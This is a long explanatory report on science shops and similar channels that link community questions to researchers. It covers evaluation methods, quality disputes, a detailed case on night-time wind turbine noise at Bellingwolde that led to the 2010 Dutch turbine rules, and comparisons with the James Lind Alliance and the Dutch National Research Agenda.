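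For *Self-evaluating participatory research projects*, Gignac, Gresle and colleagues (2021) asked nine experts to rate the tool's 64 questions from 1 to 4 for relevance and clarity, and most of the questions also for how well they represented the subject. They converted the average ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and 48 questions reached the minimum score of 0.75, equivalent to an average rating of 3.25. Because nine people are a small sample, they also calculated a margin of error and required the lower end of the range to reach 0.70. Under this stricter test, 46 of the 64 questions, or 72%, potentially needed revision.

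The experts judged whether the questions were sensible, but did not test whether projects with high scores had helped their clients. The tool also has no comparison group. According to CORDIS, InSPIRES ran 123 science shop projects in 51 months, which is enough to compare projects usefully but not to measure the effect of having a science shop.

A better test need not be expensive. Brussels had more questions than students, so some organisations got help while others with similar questions had to wait. An evaluator could contact both groups two or three years later and ask what had happened to the original problem. The groups would still differ, since students pick the topics they like. A shop could reduce this difference by drawing lots among questions of equal merit, though staff might reasonably refuse when a question was urgent.

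### The dispute over quality

Clients may be satisfied with a report that is wrong. Opponents of science shops have sometimes attacked the quality of the work. In Groningen, the physics shop measured the noise from military shooting exercises near the Marnerwaard nature reserve and found it too loud. According to the University of Groningen, this prevented the Defence Department from building a second shooting range. The department dismissed the investigation as the work of "incompetent students".

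Both sides had an interest in the matter, since the department had lost its range and the university tells the story as an example of science shops troubling powerful institutions. The university gives neither the measurements nor the department's detailed objections. But the remark as reported is about the people who did the work and does not identify a mistake. Noise measurements are also fairly easy to check, because another team can repeat them at the same place during a similar exercise. The plan's failure suggests that somebody in authority took the results seriously, though it does not prove them right.

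The department's suspicion was plausible in principle, because students are beginners and a badly placed microphone or an unusual wind can spoil a noise measurement. Science shops usually answer such doubts by pointing to supervision. Living Knowledge stresses that students work under science shop and university staff, and all the shops that Leydesdorff and Ward examined took quality control seriously. The physics shop's later study of wind turbine noise at night also went through a scientific journal's review process.

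Supervision varies. Nearly half the Brussels clients interviewed by De Marrée and colleagues thought it was insufficient, mainly because supervisors had too little time, gave students unclear instructions or were slow to comment on drafts. One client withheld a report from publication because the student had not sufficiently anonymised the interviewees. At Wageningen, a committee of five to seven people supervises the work. It includes the client and the researcher who leads the project. All the Wageningen clients surveyed were happy with the first meeting, but 14% found the results too academic and 18% thought they had the wrong focus.

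Clients can judge whether a report is readable and answers their question, but they may not notice that a sample is too small. Only specialists can assess this, and no known evaluation has had independent specialists check a random sample of science shop reports. So nobody knows whether these reports are worse than other student research or the consultants' reports that companies and ministries use against them.

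Bias is a separate concern. Beunen and colleagues reported in 2012 that voluntary groups sometimes asked researchers to defend a particular argument, because decision-makers would give more weight to a researcher's opinion. Refusing could damage the relationship with the group. Opponents may also point to the movement's history. *Science Shops in Europe* describes the Danish shops as having a political programme of democratisation and equality, and says the whole model favours the public's demand for knowledge.

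Science shops reply that they take sides in choosing the question but stay neutral about the answer. The distinction is reasonable, and drug companies and ministries also choose the questions they pay researchers to answer. A residents' group may ask for measurements of the noise from a shooting range, but it cannot choose the results. The choice of question can still influence the result, for example if a student measures only on the noisiest day. At the first meeting, staff therefore try to agree on the scope of the research, each person's role and what the client can expect. Publication is the other safeguard, since it lets opponents check the method, provided they can find the report.

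### The problem of grey literature

Most science shop results appear as grey literature, reports and theses that are not published in journals and are often hard to find. When Leydesdorff and Ward looked for the cyclists' report in 2003, it had a number in the DTU shop's library, but they could not find it online. The shop's website seemed unchanged since 1999. The federation's website did not mention the science shop in connection with the study, so an outsider could not have traced the federation's work to the two students.

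Because of this, nobody builds on good work or gives the shop credit for it. Some science shop studies may be the first on their subject. One Brussels organisation said this of theses on parental abuse, a topic on which it knew of little other research. If such a thesis stays in a cupboard, the next group with the same question has to start again. In their 2005 article, Leydesdorff and Ward pointed out that if the municipality cleaned the Danish pond after the next election, a properly archived report would show that four students had proposed it.

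A mistake in an unread thesis harms nobody's reputation, but it may still mislead the client, who has no critical reviews to consult. Evaluators cannot draw a fair sample from reports they cannot find, so they rely on the examples that shops send them. The Brussels shop puts a thesis on its website only if everyone involved agrees, so the student, the supervisor or the client can keep a weak or unwelcome study off the site.

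Full openness also has drawbacks. INTERACTS had promised anonymity to the people in its Vienna cases, but Leydesdorff and Ward identified researchers and clients by searching online with clues from the anonymised reports, so they had to remove more details before publishing. A tenants' group in conflict with a landlord may have good reason to want its name left out, even if the findings are public.

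Attempts to collect the reports in one place have had little success. The Loka Institute, an American organisation that promotes public involvement in science, built a central database during SCIPAS, but the science shops never entered their reports. Leydesdorff and Ward thought the plan was too centralised because each university wanted credit for its own work. They suggested that shops put reports on their own websites and that funders make this a condition of support. Groningen has published some of its results with open access. An online report may still contain errors that no reviewer has caught, but critics can read it and point out which measurement is wrong.

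## Wind turbine noise at night, one request followed from complaint to policy

One request to the physics science shop in Groningen is unusually well documented, from the first complaints to a government decree eight years after the shop's report. In 2001 a 30-megawatt wind park with 17 turbines opened at Rhede in Germany, just across the border from the Dutch village of Bellingwolde. People living 500 metres or more from the turbines soon complained about the noise, mostly in the late evening and at night. It annoyed some residents as far as 1.9 kilometres away, and one living 1.5 kilometres away compared it to an endless train.

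The official assessments had not predicted a noise problem. According to *Effects of the wind profile at night on wind turbine sound* (van den Berg, 2003), a German study had forecast at most 43 decibels at the houses, 2 below the German limit. A Dutch consultancy had concluded that the park would also meet the Dutch limits.

### The request and the money

The residents formed a neighbourhood group, but the operator cited the assessments and refused to act. A German court rejected their case on procedural grounds, and a Dutch court would want arguments that only experts could supply. The physics shop, where most questions were about noise, had just published a report explaining why turbines might be louder at night than the official method predicted. The group asked the shop to measure whether this was happening in Bellingwolde.

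The province of Groningen subsidised the measurements. Frits van den Berg, a physicist on the shop's staff, carried them out with a physics student, Richard de Graaf. *The sound of high winds* (van den Berg, 2006), the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, traces the idea to a remark by Walter Flight, who lived near some turbines. Flight had seen them turning fast while the air in his garden was completely still. Van den Berg recognised the effect at once because he taught a course that covered it.

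### Why the forecast failed at night

The noise of a turbine depends on the wind at its hub, the centre of the rotor, which at Rhede was 98 metres above the ground. Noise assessments usually started from the wind speed at 10 metres and converted it with a formula known as the logarithmic wind profile:

v = v₁₀ × log(h/z) ÷ log(10/z)

Here v is the wind speed at a height of h metres, and v₁₀ is the wind speed at 10 metres. The roughness length z describes how much the surface slows the wind, and is about 0.03 metres for land with low vegetation. The formula does not depend on the weather or the time of day, so it always gives the same ratio between the wind speeds at the hub and at 10 metres.

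This works fairly well by day. The sun heats the ground, warm air rises, and the mixing keeps wind speeds at different heights fairly similar. On a clear night the ground cools and chills the air above it. This heavier air stays where it is, so the layers of air slide over each other with little mixing. The wind near the ground drops, while the wind at 100 metres keeps blowing or picks up. Meteorologists call this a stable atmosphere. Two weather stations in the north of the Netherlands recorded it during about a third of night hours.

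A second formula, the power law, can take stability into account:

v = v₁₀ × (h/10)ᵐ

The exponent m increases as the air becomes more stable. A German air quality guideline gives values from 0.09 for very unstable air to 0.41 for very stable air. The power law is an engineering rule without a basis in physical theory, but it makes the size of the error easy to see.

Suppose the wind at 10 metres is a light 4 metres per second. The logarithmic profile multiplies this by log(98/0.03) ÷ log(10/0.03), or 3.51 ÷ 2.52, which is about 1.4, so the predicted wind at the hub height of 98 metres is 5.6 metres per second. For very stable air, the power law multiplies it by 9.8 to the power 0.41, or about 2.5, which gives a hub wind of about 10 metres per second, 1.8 times the first prediction.

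The difference matters because these turbines speed up with the wind, from 10 revolutions per minute in a hub wind of 2.5 metres per second to 22 at 12 metres per second or more. Over that range, each turbine's sound power rises from 83 to 106 decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, which people hear as roughly twice as loud. The calm air near the ground also makes the turbines easier to hear, because fewer leaves rustle to mask them.

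### Four months of measurements

From May to September 2002, an unattended microphone and wind meters recorded for 1,435 hours, including 417 at night. They were placed first 400 metres from the nearest turbines and then 1,500 metres from them, beside a house. Turbine noise is steadier than traffic or birdsong, so van den Berg counted the turbines as the dominant source whenever the sound level varied little within five minutes.

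| | At 400 metres | At 1,500 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Night hours measured | 105 | 312 |
| Share of night hours in which turbines dominated | 72% | 38% |
| Share of daytime hours in which turbines dominated | 4% | 0.7% |
| Largest gap between measured and predicted level | 15 decibels | 18 decibels |

A gap of 15 decibels means about 30 times the predicted sound energy. It occurred when the wind at a height of 10 metres was 3 or 4 metres per second, the most common speeds at night. On average, the levels 400 metres away were within half a decibel of the prediction for very stable air. The levels in the loudest hours implied a wind at hub height 2.6 times as strong as the logarithmic profile predicted, enough to drive the turbines at full speed when there was almost no wind near the ground. At 1,500 metres, about 3 decibels of the 18-decibel gap came from a different error, in the official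 model of how sound travels over long distances.

The highest level measured was only about 2 decibels above the highest level forecast, not 15. The assessment had forecast its highest level for strong winds, which are noisy themselves, but the turbines also reached that level on quiet nights. The averages leave out hours when other sounds dominated, so they probably overstate the noise of a typical night, especially at 1,500 metres.

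The operator had promised data on power output and rotation speed but withdrew the offer after the measurements began, so Van den Berg had to count passing blades by eye and work out the wind at the hub indirectly. Older measurements from a 200-metre mast at Cabauw, in the west of the country, provide direct support. The thesis uses a sample of twelve nights from 1973. On the six nights when the air was clearly warmer higher up, a sign of stability, the exponent m ranged from 0.43 to 0.72, above even the guideline's value for very stable air.

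The sound also changed at night, when residents heard a low thumping about once a second, as each blade passed the tower. A recording 750 metres from the turbines showed pulses of up to 5 or 6 decibels. Van den Berg first proposed that several turbines, turning at almost the same speed in the steady night wind, sometimes produced their faint swishes at the same moment. Two coinciding swishes make a pulse 3 decibels stronger, and three make it 5 decibels stronger.

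### From the journal paper to a survey of residents

The *Journal of Sound and Vibration* accepted the paper in September 2003, and consultants and worried residents from several countries wrote to the science shop. But the paper did not explain why a single turbine could also thump at night, with no sound from other turbines to coincide with its own. A grant from the British Renewable Energy Foundation helped van den Berg to study this. He found that in stable air a blade meets much stronger wind at the top of its circle than at the bottom. For a modern turbine, this raises the variation in sound from about 2 decibels by day to about 5 at night. He published a second journal paper in 2005 and received his doctorate in May 2006.

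The faculty let van den Berg spend half his working time on doctoral research for two years, but it had no money for a substitute, so he fitted his usual work into the other half. His thesis corrected the earlier work. It reduced the error in the long-distance sound model from 3 decibels to 1.5 or less, except on one unusual night, and accepted another researcher's finding that the swish heard close to a turbine comes from the blade on its way down, not from the blade passing the tower.

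The measurements showed how loud the turbines were, but not how many people were bothered by noise at those levels. With EU funding, van den Berg joined researchers from Gothenburg and from Groningen's medical science shop in a postal survey of people across the Netherlands who lived within 2.5 kilometres of a modern turbine. *Project WINDFARMperception* (van den Berg, Pedersen and colleagues, 2008) reports 725 replies, a response rate of 37%.

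Among people with no financial interest in the turbines, the share who were rather or very annoyed outdoors rose from 2% where the calculated noise level was below 30 decibels to 25% at 40 to 45 decibels. Noise level explains only part of the reaction. People who earned money from turbines reported almost no annoyance, although they usually lived closer, and annoyance was much more likely where people could see the turbines. Interrupted sleep was more common above 45 decibels, but the survey found no sign of other direct effects on health. Annoyed residents also had more trouble falling asleep and more stress, but a survey at one point in time could not show which caused which. The response rate also leaves room for bias, since people with complaints may have been more willing to reply.

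### Objections from the wind industry

The Windkoepel, an organisation of wind energy supporters, paid a consultant, Kerkers, to review the science shop's first report on Rhede. According to van den Berg, Kerkers did not object to the physics but called the results inaccurate because the measurements close to the turbines had not followed the international standard. Kerkers had apparently also written a noise forecast for the park in 1999.

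The objection was correct about procedure. The standard required all the other turbines to stand still, which only the operator could arrange. It also required a round board one metre wide under the microphone, which in one place would have meant clearing potato plants. Van den Berg used the side of an equipment case instead and found that it gave the same reading as a smooth road surface. A stronger check compared the sound power of the turbines with the level 400 metres away. The measured difference averaged 57.9 decibels, and the sound model predicted 58.0. In any case, the claim that the nights were louder than predicted rested on the measurements farther away, which the objection did not concern.

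A turbine manufacturer's spokesman made the better point that electricity production should be higher at night if the wind at the hub really was stronger then. Van den Berg used a full year of wind data from Cabauw to calculate the output of an 80-metre turbine. It would produce more at night and less by day than the logarithmic profile implied, and 14% to 20% more over the year. He used measured wind rather than the production records the spokesman had in mind, but the result directly confirmed the stronger night wind.

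Critics could also ask whether Rhede was unusual. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, which advised the government, thought that thumping was "likely to be very rare". Measurements at other fairly flat sites suggest that at least the underlying wind pattern is common. The wind speed at 80 metres was 1.25 to 1.5 times that at 10 metres by day, and 1.7 to 4.3 times at night. The effect is harder to predict in mountains. A Swedish conference paper had already reported in 1998 that a smaller turbine was 5 decibels louder at night than expected, but nobody had followed it up.

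### What changed in the Dutch rules

Mulder wrote in 2025 that the doctoral study disproved official models and led to policy changes "after five years". Dutch law largely supports this. In October 2010, four and a half years after the doctorate, the government changed its rules for wind turbines. The explanatory note to *wijziging milieuregels windturbines* (2010), published in the official gazette Staatsblad, cites the thesis and a Canadian study as evidence that the existing method underestimated night winds at 80 to 100 metres. The government therefore introduced a separate calculation method for turbines. The industry association asked it to refer to existing methods and international standards instead, but the government declined, partly because the international standard started from the wind at 10 metres. The detailed rules in Staatscourant (2010) refer to wind speed at hub height.

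The decree names a science shop's work as a reason for changing the law, which is rare. The new calculation method was better, but it did not make nights quieter. Officials used it to convert the old limits of 50 decibels by day, 45 in the evening and 40 at night into a yearly average of 47 decibels on the Lden scale, which adds 5 decibels to evening noise and 10 to night noise. They intended the conversion to be neutral, so that existing practice could continue. They expected about 9% of people living at the limit to be severely annoyed, which they considered comparable to what the rules for roads, railways and industry allowed. The cabinet also wanted to double onshore wind capacity, and the decree was meant to speed up construction.

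Many of the roughly 85 responses to the draft complained that it relaxed the limits. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Socialist MP Jansen proposed replacing the yearly average with a night limit of 41 decibels. The government kept the average and added the night limit. The added limit made little difference, because a turbine that produces a constant 41 decibels at a house already reaches about 47 on the Lden scale.

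The decree also went against one of van den Berg's main recommendations, that residents should have a way to check noise at their homes without the operator's help. According to the Staatsblad note, using a yearly average made enforcement by measuring at homes almost impossible. Inspectors would instead measure the turbine's sound power and calculate the level at the house. Because Dutch rules do not apply in Germany, the people who had brought the question probably gained little from the decree.

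The limits lasted until June 2021, when the country's highest administrative court ruled that the government should have assessed their environmental effects first. Local authorities then had to choose and justify their own limits for new wind parks. The government introduced temporary rules for existing parks and extended them in 2025 (Staatscourant, 2025). The ruling was about procedure and did not challenge the finding on night wind.

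The replacement was still a draft in August 2026, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026). That month the cabinet chose a minimum distance between turbines and homes of twice the height of the blade tip. The industry association NedZero called this false certainty because every location is different, Dagblad010's *Brancheclub* (2026) reported. A turbine like those at Rhede reaches 133 metres, so the rule would require a distance of 266 metres. This would not have prevented the problem, because the nearest house in the original complaint was already 500 metres away. Concern about the rule has continued, and in November 2026 the government answered a letter from a group of doctors in *Reactie op verzoek commissie over de factsheet van Artsencollectief Windwiki m.b.t. windturbinegeluid* (2026).

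Later research supports the physics more clearly than an effect on sleep. *Factsheet gezondheidseffecten van windturbinegeluid* (2026), from the Dutch public health institute RIVM, explains that turbines are easier to hear at night and often sound more rhythmic after sunset, for the reasons van den Berg gave. The institute relies on a literature review he co-wrote, so this confirmation is not entirely independent. The institute finds a clear link between noise level and annoyance but conflicting results on sleep. State secretary Bertram (2026) gave parliament the same assessment.

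The 9% estimate behind the 2010 limit came from two Swedish surveys and one Dutch survey, probably the one from Groningen. Turbines have since become taller and more numerous. RIVM is now carrying out a new study of annoyance and sleep and expects to report in early 2027.

### Why it worked, and why it is not typical

The science shop employed van den Berg, who knew both acoustics and atmospheric physics, so the residents did not have to persuade a busy professor to take an interest. Van den Berg had already criticised consultants for relying too much on information from the companies that paid them. A permanent post also let van den Berg work on the question for years, through a court case and hostile reviews, and pursue a puzzle that the first paper had left open. A student with three or four months for a thesis could have helped with the measurements, as de Graaf did, but could hardly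 have answered the later objections.

The claim was also easy to test. The official method predicted a noise level in decibels for each wind speed, and anyone with a microphone and a wind meter could compare it with the real level. The error was in a standard formula, so one well-measured case cast doubt on forecasts for tall turbines throughout the country. Many questions from civil society, such as whether a charity's advice service helps people, have no official forecast to check.

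The timing also helped, because the government was already rewriting its turbine rules to build more wind parks and could adopt a more accurate method without tightening the limits. Officials might have resisted the finding for longer if accepting it had meant closing turbines.

Evaluations do not show how often science shop projects influence national rules. Most science shops have coordinators who find researchers, rather than specialists who spend years on research themselves. Even in Groningen, the arrangement that allowed such specialist work was insecure. In 2006, as van den Berg was finishing the thesis, the faculty board proposed closing all four of its science shops, including the one for physics, because of large deficits.

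## Other channels that carry public questions to researchers

The residents of Bellingwolde brought one question to a science shop, and a physicist there answered it. Other programmes also take questions from people outside research but handle them differently. The James Lind Alliance in Britain ranks questions from patients and clinicians and then tries to persuade funders to pay for the research. The Dutch government used thousands of questions from the public to shape a national grant programme. Smaller programmes in Quebec, France and the United States help one group at a time, like a science shop, but differ in how the group reaches a researcher or who does the work.

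### How the James Lind Alliance chooses ten questions

The James Lind Alliance (JLA) runs priority-setting exercises, which collect questions from people affected by a problem and rank the questions to guide research funders. The physician Iain Chalmers started it in 2004, according to *Ideometrics*. *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders* attributes its founding to a "marked mismatch" between the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted tested and those that researchers were testing.

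Each exercise covers one condition or topic, such as asthma or childhood disability. Anyone connected with the topic can start one, including a patient, a carer or a researcher. The organisers have to raise the money themselves, from charities or other bodies with no commercial interest in the subject. The JLA supplies a trained adviser and a guidebook. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) funds the JLA, which had only 2.5 full-time posts in 2020.

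*What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) describes eight steps. In an invented example of how they affect a question, a man with tinnitus notices that the ringing in his ears is worse after a bad night's sleep and wants to know whether sleeping pills would help.

First, patients, carers and clinicians form a steering group. The group then sends out a survey, in which the man writes down his question. Next, the organisers sort the answers and merge similar ones into a longlist of 40 to 70 questions. His might become "Does treating insomnia reduce tinnitus?" A second survey ranks the longlist, and the organisers check that research has not already answered the questions, which leaves a shortlist of 20 to 30. Patients, carers and clinicians then agree on a Top 10 at a workshop, and the organisers publish the shortlist and the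 Top 10. The last two steps, which the JLA added later and which are less developed, are to work with funders and researchers and to monitor what happens to the priorities.

Between one in seven and one in four longlisted questions reach the Top 10. Losses before the longlist are harder to measure, because merging questions keeps their subject but may drop the detail that mattered to the person who asked.

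The man with tinnitus never gets a personal answer. If a good trial of sleeping pills already exists, his question is dropped from the list. A science shop would look up the trial and tell him what it found. Complaints about poor services are also left out of the ranking, and some organisers had not planned what to do with them. Diabetes UK, which led the exercise on type 2 diabetes, passed such complaints to its quality of care department.

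### Whether anyone funded the top tens

Drury, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, report that these exercises are considered the "gold standard". This is a reasonable view of how they choose questions, but there is much less evidence about what happens to the questions afterwards. In 2020 Staley and colleagues knew of no formal audit of how many Top 10 questions had received research funding.

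Interviewers spoke to 20 people who knew about 25 of the priority-setting exercises. The organisers of the exercise on mild to moderate hearing loss found nine funded projects on their priorities, including studentships, fellowships, literature reviews and a feasibility study. The organisers of the exercise on Lyme disease, whose chronic form is medically disputed, could not recruit any clinical researchers for their steering group. Seven years later, no research in Britain had addressed their priorities.

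Even nine projects may overstate the influence of a Top 10. Researchers tended to cite a priority to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. Staley and colleagues heard of nobody who had changed plans to take up a priority or dropped a topic because it was not on a list. Some interviewees worried that researchers would fit a favourite idea into a broadly worded priority. The sample was small and included only three researchers who had worked with a list without helping to make it. But the two interviewers had long experience of supporting JLA exercises and little reason to play down their effect.

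A funder can also misunderstand a question. One Top 10 included a question about how parenting styles affect the treatment of young people with mental health problems. Funders thought it was about parents who had mental health problems themselves. Another funder invited proposals on a priority without talking to anyone who had helped to choose it, and worded the invitation so badly that nobody could write a suitable proposal.

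Parents of disabled children prevented a similar failure. Their Top 10 included the management of continence problems, and the NIHR invited researchers to survey what the health service was doing about them. The parents pointed out that this would miss what families did for themselves. They helped write an application that covered both, the NIHR funded it, and two of the parents became co-investigators. This is close to what science shops call mediation, except that it came after the ranking. Staley and colleagues found that few organisers had involved patients after the ranking.

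Exercises led by a charity with its own research budget have an advantage because the charity can pay for some of the studies. Parkinson's UK, for example, joined other charities to fund research on incontinence, which was on several lists. None of the charities interviewed funded only Top 10 questions, because patients may not think to ask about basic biology that later leads to a treatment. Where no charity exists, a list may have nobody to promote it. The same person led the exercises on eczema and on cellulitis, a skin infection, and found that only eczema had an organisation that could continue the work afterwards.

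Competition between lists has also grown. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* reports that more than 100 groups had used the method by 2020 and more than 150 had published priorities by 2024. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* puts the total at over 200. At ten questions each, that is about 2,000 top priorities, though many overlap.

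The same article describes an exercise with much better follow-through. In 2015 a network of researchers in children's emergency medicine collected 60 questions from its members. Members have since studied most of the questions chosen as priorities, and the results helped to update national guidelines. However, no patients or families took part. The researchers were choosing questions for their own research, so they hardly needed to persuade anyone.

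### How 11,700 Dutch questions became 140

The Dutch National Research Agenda (Nationale Wetenschapsagenda) began in 2014, when the cabinet asked the Knowledge Coalition to draw up a research agenda for the whole country. The coalition consisted of universities, medical centres, the national academy, the research council NWO, applied research institutes and two employers' organisations. It had no trade unions, patient groups or environmental organisations. Critics of the 1974 white paper on science policy had complained of the same omission in the bodies it proposed.

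In 2015 anyone in the Netherlands could submit a question, alone or for a group. Henk Molenaar recalls that some academics feared that "the man in the street" would steer research. The coalition received 11,700 questions, far more than it expected. About half came from the general public and half from scientists, according to *Excellentie door verbinding* (2022), the Externe evaluatiecommissie's evaluation of the programme. The questions ranged widely, and Technopolis Group gives "Is the universe a computer?" as an example.

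Juries of leading researchers sorted the questions into clusters and wrote a broader question for each cluster. Three conferences then discussed these broader questions from the standpoints of science, society and economic competitiveness. Further merging left 140 questions, each representing an average of 84 submissions. The coalition grouped the 140 under 25 "routes", on subjects such as the energy transition, sport and the living past. For each route, a network of researchers and other organisations wrote a more detailed agenda.

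Nearly every question could count as part of some cluster, which made the agenda inclusive but didn't show people whether their question had been successful, as a ranking would have. It also made it hard to say that researchers had ignored a particular question. Organisers held festivals and living-room lectures, but nobody was responsible for answering each person who had written in.

Others have since held similar consultations for a single city or subject. Utrecht residents submitted more than 1,200 questions in 2021, including one about where all the rats in the street had suddenly come from, according to Universiteit Utrecht's *Utrechtse Wetenschapsagenda* (2023). In *Een maatschappelijke onderzoeksagenda voor AI*, van der Burg and van den Ende (2024) asked the Dutch public about priorities for AI research.

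### What the agenda paid for

The first funding, in 2017, went to eight trial projects of up to €2.5 million each. In 2018 the education ministry put NWO in charge of a permanent programme, which had a budget of €130 million in 2020. Most of its research money went to consortia, large teams of researchers from several disciplines with partners from outside science. In 2020, five years after the public had sent in its questions, NWO funded 17 consortia from the first round and 21 from the second.

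These 38 projects do not each correspond to one of the public's questions. In the first round, applicants could use the agenda as inspiration without starting from any of its questions. NWO later tightened the rules, but the evaluation committee found that most of the route networks still saw little or no connection between their agendas and the funded projects. Some applicants reported that proposals closely matched to an agenda often failed. The committee blamed this partly on the agendas, which were too broad to exclude much, and partly on reviewers who emphasised traditional scientific excellence.

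Applying also took a lot of time. About 35% of preliminary applications went forward, and NWO funded about 20% of the full proposals, so about 7% of teams succeeded. The others had persuaded museums, municipalities or patient groups to spend time on plans that were never funded. The committee thought this was worse for the outside partners than for academics, who are used to rejection.

Most of the money went to universities and medical centres, and much of it paid for PhD researchers. Across the funded projects, 315 outside organisations contributed €19.6 million, and the rules barred them from receiving any of the grant. A residents' association could hardly afford to join on these terms, and academics mostly set the direction of the research.

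Government departments got more of what they wanted through a separate part of the programme, in which ministries proposed subjects, worked out the details with NWO and usually paid half the cost. Agreeing on a programme could take two years, but about 41% of the proposals succeeded, and the committee saw a much stronger link between the original question and the research. Unlike the individuals who wrote in during 2015, the ministries had staff to negotiate and money to contribute.

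The committee still considered the agenda valuable. Most projects were too recent to judge by their results, but the committee credited the programme with new networks across disciplines and better conditions for useful research. It recommended letting civil society organisations lead applications, paying them to prepare proposals and giving half the ordinary seats on the programme committee to people with a social rather than a scientific perspective.

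Ten years after the consultation, the agenda still consisted of the 140 questions and 25 routes, according to a March 2025 call for proposals (NWO, 2025). That year's call for consortia offered up to €7.25 million per theme, with at most one award for each. NWO later raised the total from €81 million to €87 million, enough for twelve awards of the maximum size (NWO, 2025).

### The budget by 2026

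The programme was therefore still making large grants in 2025, but its total budget for 2026 is uncertain. Research Professional News' *The Dutch Research Agenda incorporates thousands of questions submitted by the public* gives €130 million a year, the same as the ministry's figure for 2020. That would be roughly a tenth of NWO's budget, which rose from about €1 billion to €1.5 billion over the period covered by a recent evaluation that the upper house of parliament discussed (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

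The education minister Bruins later decided to cut NWO's funding by €8 million from 2026, rising to €21.9 million a year from 2029, on top of earlier reductions, according to Delta's *Additional millions cut in NWO grants*. In April 2026 a new minister, Letschert, announced a permanent increase of €428 million a year for research and science. The detailed plan, published in June in the Ministerie van OCW's *Hoger Onderwijs-, Onderzoek- en Wetenschapsbeleid* (2026), reverses one temporary cut by giving NWO an extra €10 million a year from 2027 to 2031.

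The June plan does not mention the National Research Agenda. The €10 million makes up for cuts to areas such as NWO's open competition, research facilities and European partnerships, though NWO can decide how to spend it. The largest item in the permanent increase is €132 million a year for plans that universities draw up together. The cabinet wants the plans to focus on four fields it considers crucial to future prosperity, including energy technology and the life sciences. The public's questions from 2015 seem to have little influence on how the government will spend the new money.

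### Three programmes that keep the group involved

The Université du Québec à Montréal gives outside groups access to its researchers through formal agreements. It signed the first in 1976 with two trade union federations and another in 1982 with Relais-femmes, an organisation that connects women's groups with researchers. A university office helps the groups develop a project and find a professor, much as a science shop would. The main difference is that the unions and women's groups are permanent partners with a recognised claim on the university's time. The university supports the work partly by releasing professors from some of their teaching.

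A permanent agreement lets a professor build expertise over many requests. The biologist Karen Messing, for example, spent decades working with Quebec unions on women's health at work. The Amsterdam shop had struggled to turn separate union questions into a research programme of this kind. However, the arrangement is better suited to federations that can negotiate with a university than to a few neighbours with a problem. Messing's work also provides little evidence of how often an ordinary request led to a change.

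The regional council of Île-de-France, the region around Paris, started PICRI in 2005 to fund partnerships between researchers and citizens. A public laboratory and a non-profit association had to apply together, and the region funded the projects it selected for up to three years. The association helped design and carry out the research instead of waiting for a report. Such funding can cover the association's own work, which a science shop rarely pays for. But an association needed a willing researcher before it could apply, and finding one is the hardest part for many science shop clients. The number of funded projects would not show how many associations gave up before applying.

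The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a society of earth and space scientists, runs Thriving Earth Exchange for communities facing problems such as floods, pollution or climate change. Local and tribal governments, grassroots groups and non-profits can apply. The programme matches each with a volunteer scientist and a "fellow", who manages the project and keeps everyone in touch, usually for 6 to 18 months. AGU's *Thriving Earth Exchange* describes the service as free to communities. Because the scientists volunteer, the programme mainly has to pay for matching, training and support.

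Thriving Earth Exchange has launched more than 350 projects in at least 13 countries. In 2018 it completed ten projects and launched more than twice as many. Its review of 2021 lists six completed projects, including one on the effects of volcanic rock mining on rural communities in Washington State. These figures do not prove that most projects failed, because a fast-growing programme will have more projects under way than finished. The programme acknowledges that some projects do not go as designed, but says that all of them produce something relevant to the community.

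By the end of 2019, Thriving Earth Exchange had worked in 100 communities with more than 17 million residents. This total is its main measure of reach, but it is a weak one because most of those residents had probably never heard of the project. One project, which helped a food distribution centre prepare for floods, may account for nearly half of the total, because the centre serves more than 8 million people. One of the smallest looked at whether a pond in a town of 4,000 needed cleaning up. Thriving Earth Exchange's *Community of Los Queñes, Chile* also reports that residents of Adel, Georgia, reached a settlement in December 2022 with a company that planned to build a wood pellet plant there. This result is more concrete, but it is unclear how much the scientific help contributed to it.

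### Answering one group or steering a budget

| Channel | Who may ask | Who selects | Who pays | Does the asker get an answer? | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science shop | Mostly civil society groups | Shop staff, supervisors and students | Mostly the university | Usually, if the shop accepts the question | Many satisfied clients, few proven policy changes |
| James Lind Alliance | Patients, carers and clinicians | The same groups, by survey and workshop | Charities and others for the ranking, separate funders for the research | Only if someone funds and completes a study | Some funded studies, no audit by 2020 |
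| Dutch National Research Agenda | Anyone in the Netherlands, in 2015 | Researchers, then NWO | Mostly the state | Not individually | 38 large projects from two rounds, weak link to the questions |
| Montreal agreements | Unions, women's groups and other community groups | The university with its partners | The university and outside grants | Yes, for accepted projects | Long-running research on work and health |
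| PICRI | Associations with a research partner | The regional council | The region | Yes, as a partner in the research | Not comparable |
| Thriving Earth Exchange | Communities and local governments | Programme staff | AGU and partners, with volunteer labour | Usually, if the project finishes | Over 350 projects launched |

These channels lose questions at different points. In 2022 the Wageningen science shop received 68 requests, answered 52 of them directly and started 11 projects. It loses questions mainly before first contact, because many people never hear of the shop. A JLA exercise cuts a longlist of up to 70 questions to ten, and an unknown number of those then go unfunded. The Dutch agenda openly rejected very few questions, but it reduced 11,700 to 140 and then funded projects that often had little to do with them.

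Steering a budget can still be worth these losses. The maximum award from the Dutch agenda, €7.25 million, would fund about 200 Wageningen projects at that shop's limit of €35,000, but those projects could not replace a clinical trial with thousands of patients or ten years of measurements in the North Sea. If nobody has tested the treatment, the man with tinnitus needs such a trial, which a student cannot run. A good trial would also help other patients with tinnitus. The people worried about their pond need a few water samples this summer, and a place in a national agenda would not help them.

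The Amsterdam founders feared that research on general themes would lose touch with the people who had asked the questions, and this happened with the Dutch agenda. The JLA stays closer to those people because patients and carers help decide which questions to drop at each stage until the Top 10 remain, but it has the same difficulty once researchers turn a priority into a study.

Control over funding seems to matter more than the number of questions collected. Ministries that paid half the cost got research close to their questions, and charities with their own funds could act on a Top 10. Tilburg's science shop did something similar on a small scale with its jointly funded PhD projects. These are only a few cases, and the successful groups also had staff and contacts. Still, a government that wants the public to influence research could reserve part of the budget for the public's questions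 and let some of the people who asked them help choose the projects.

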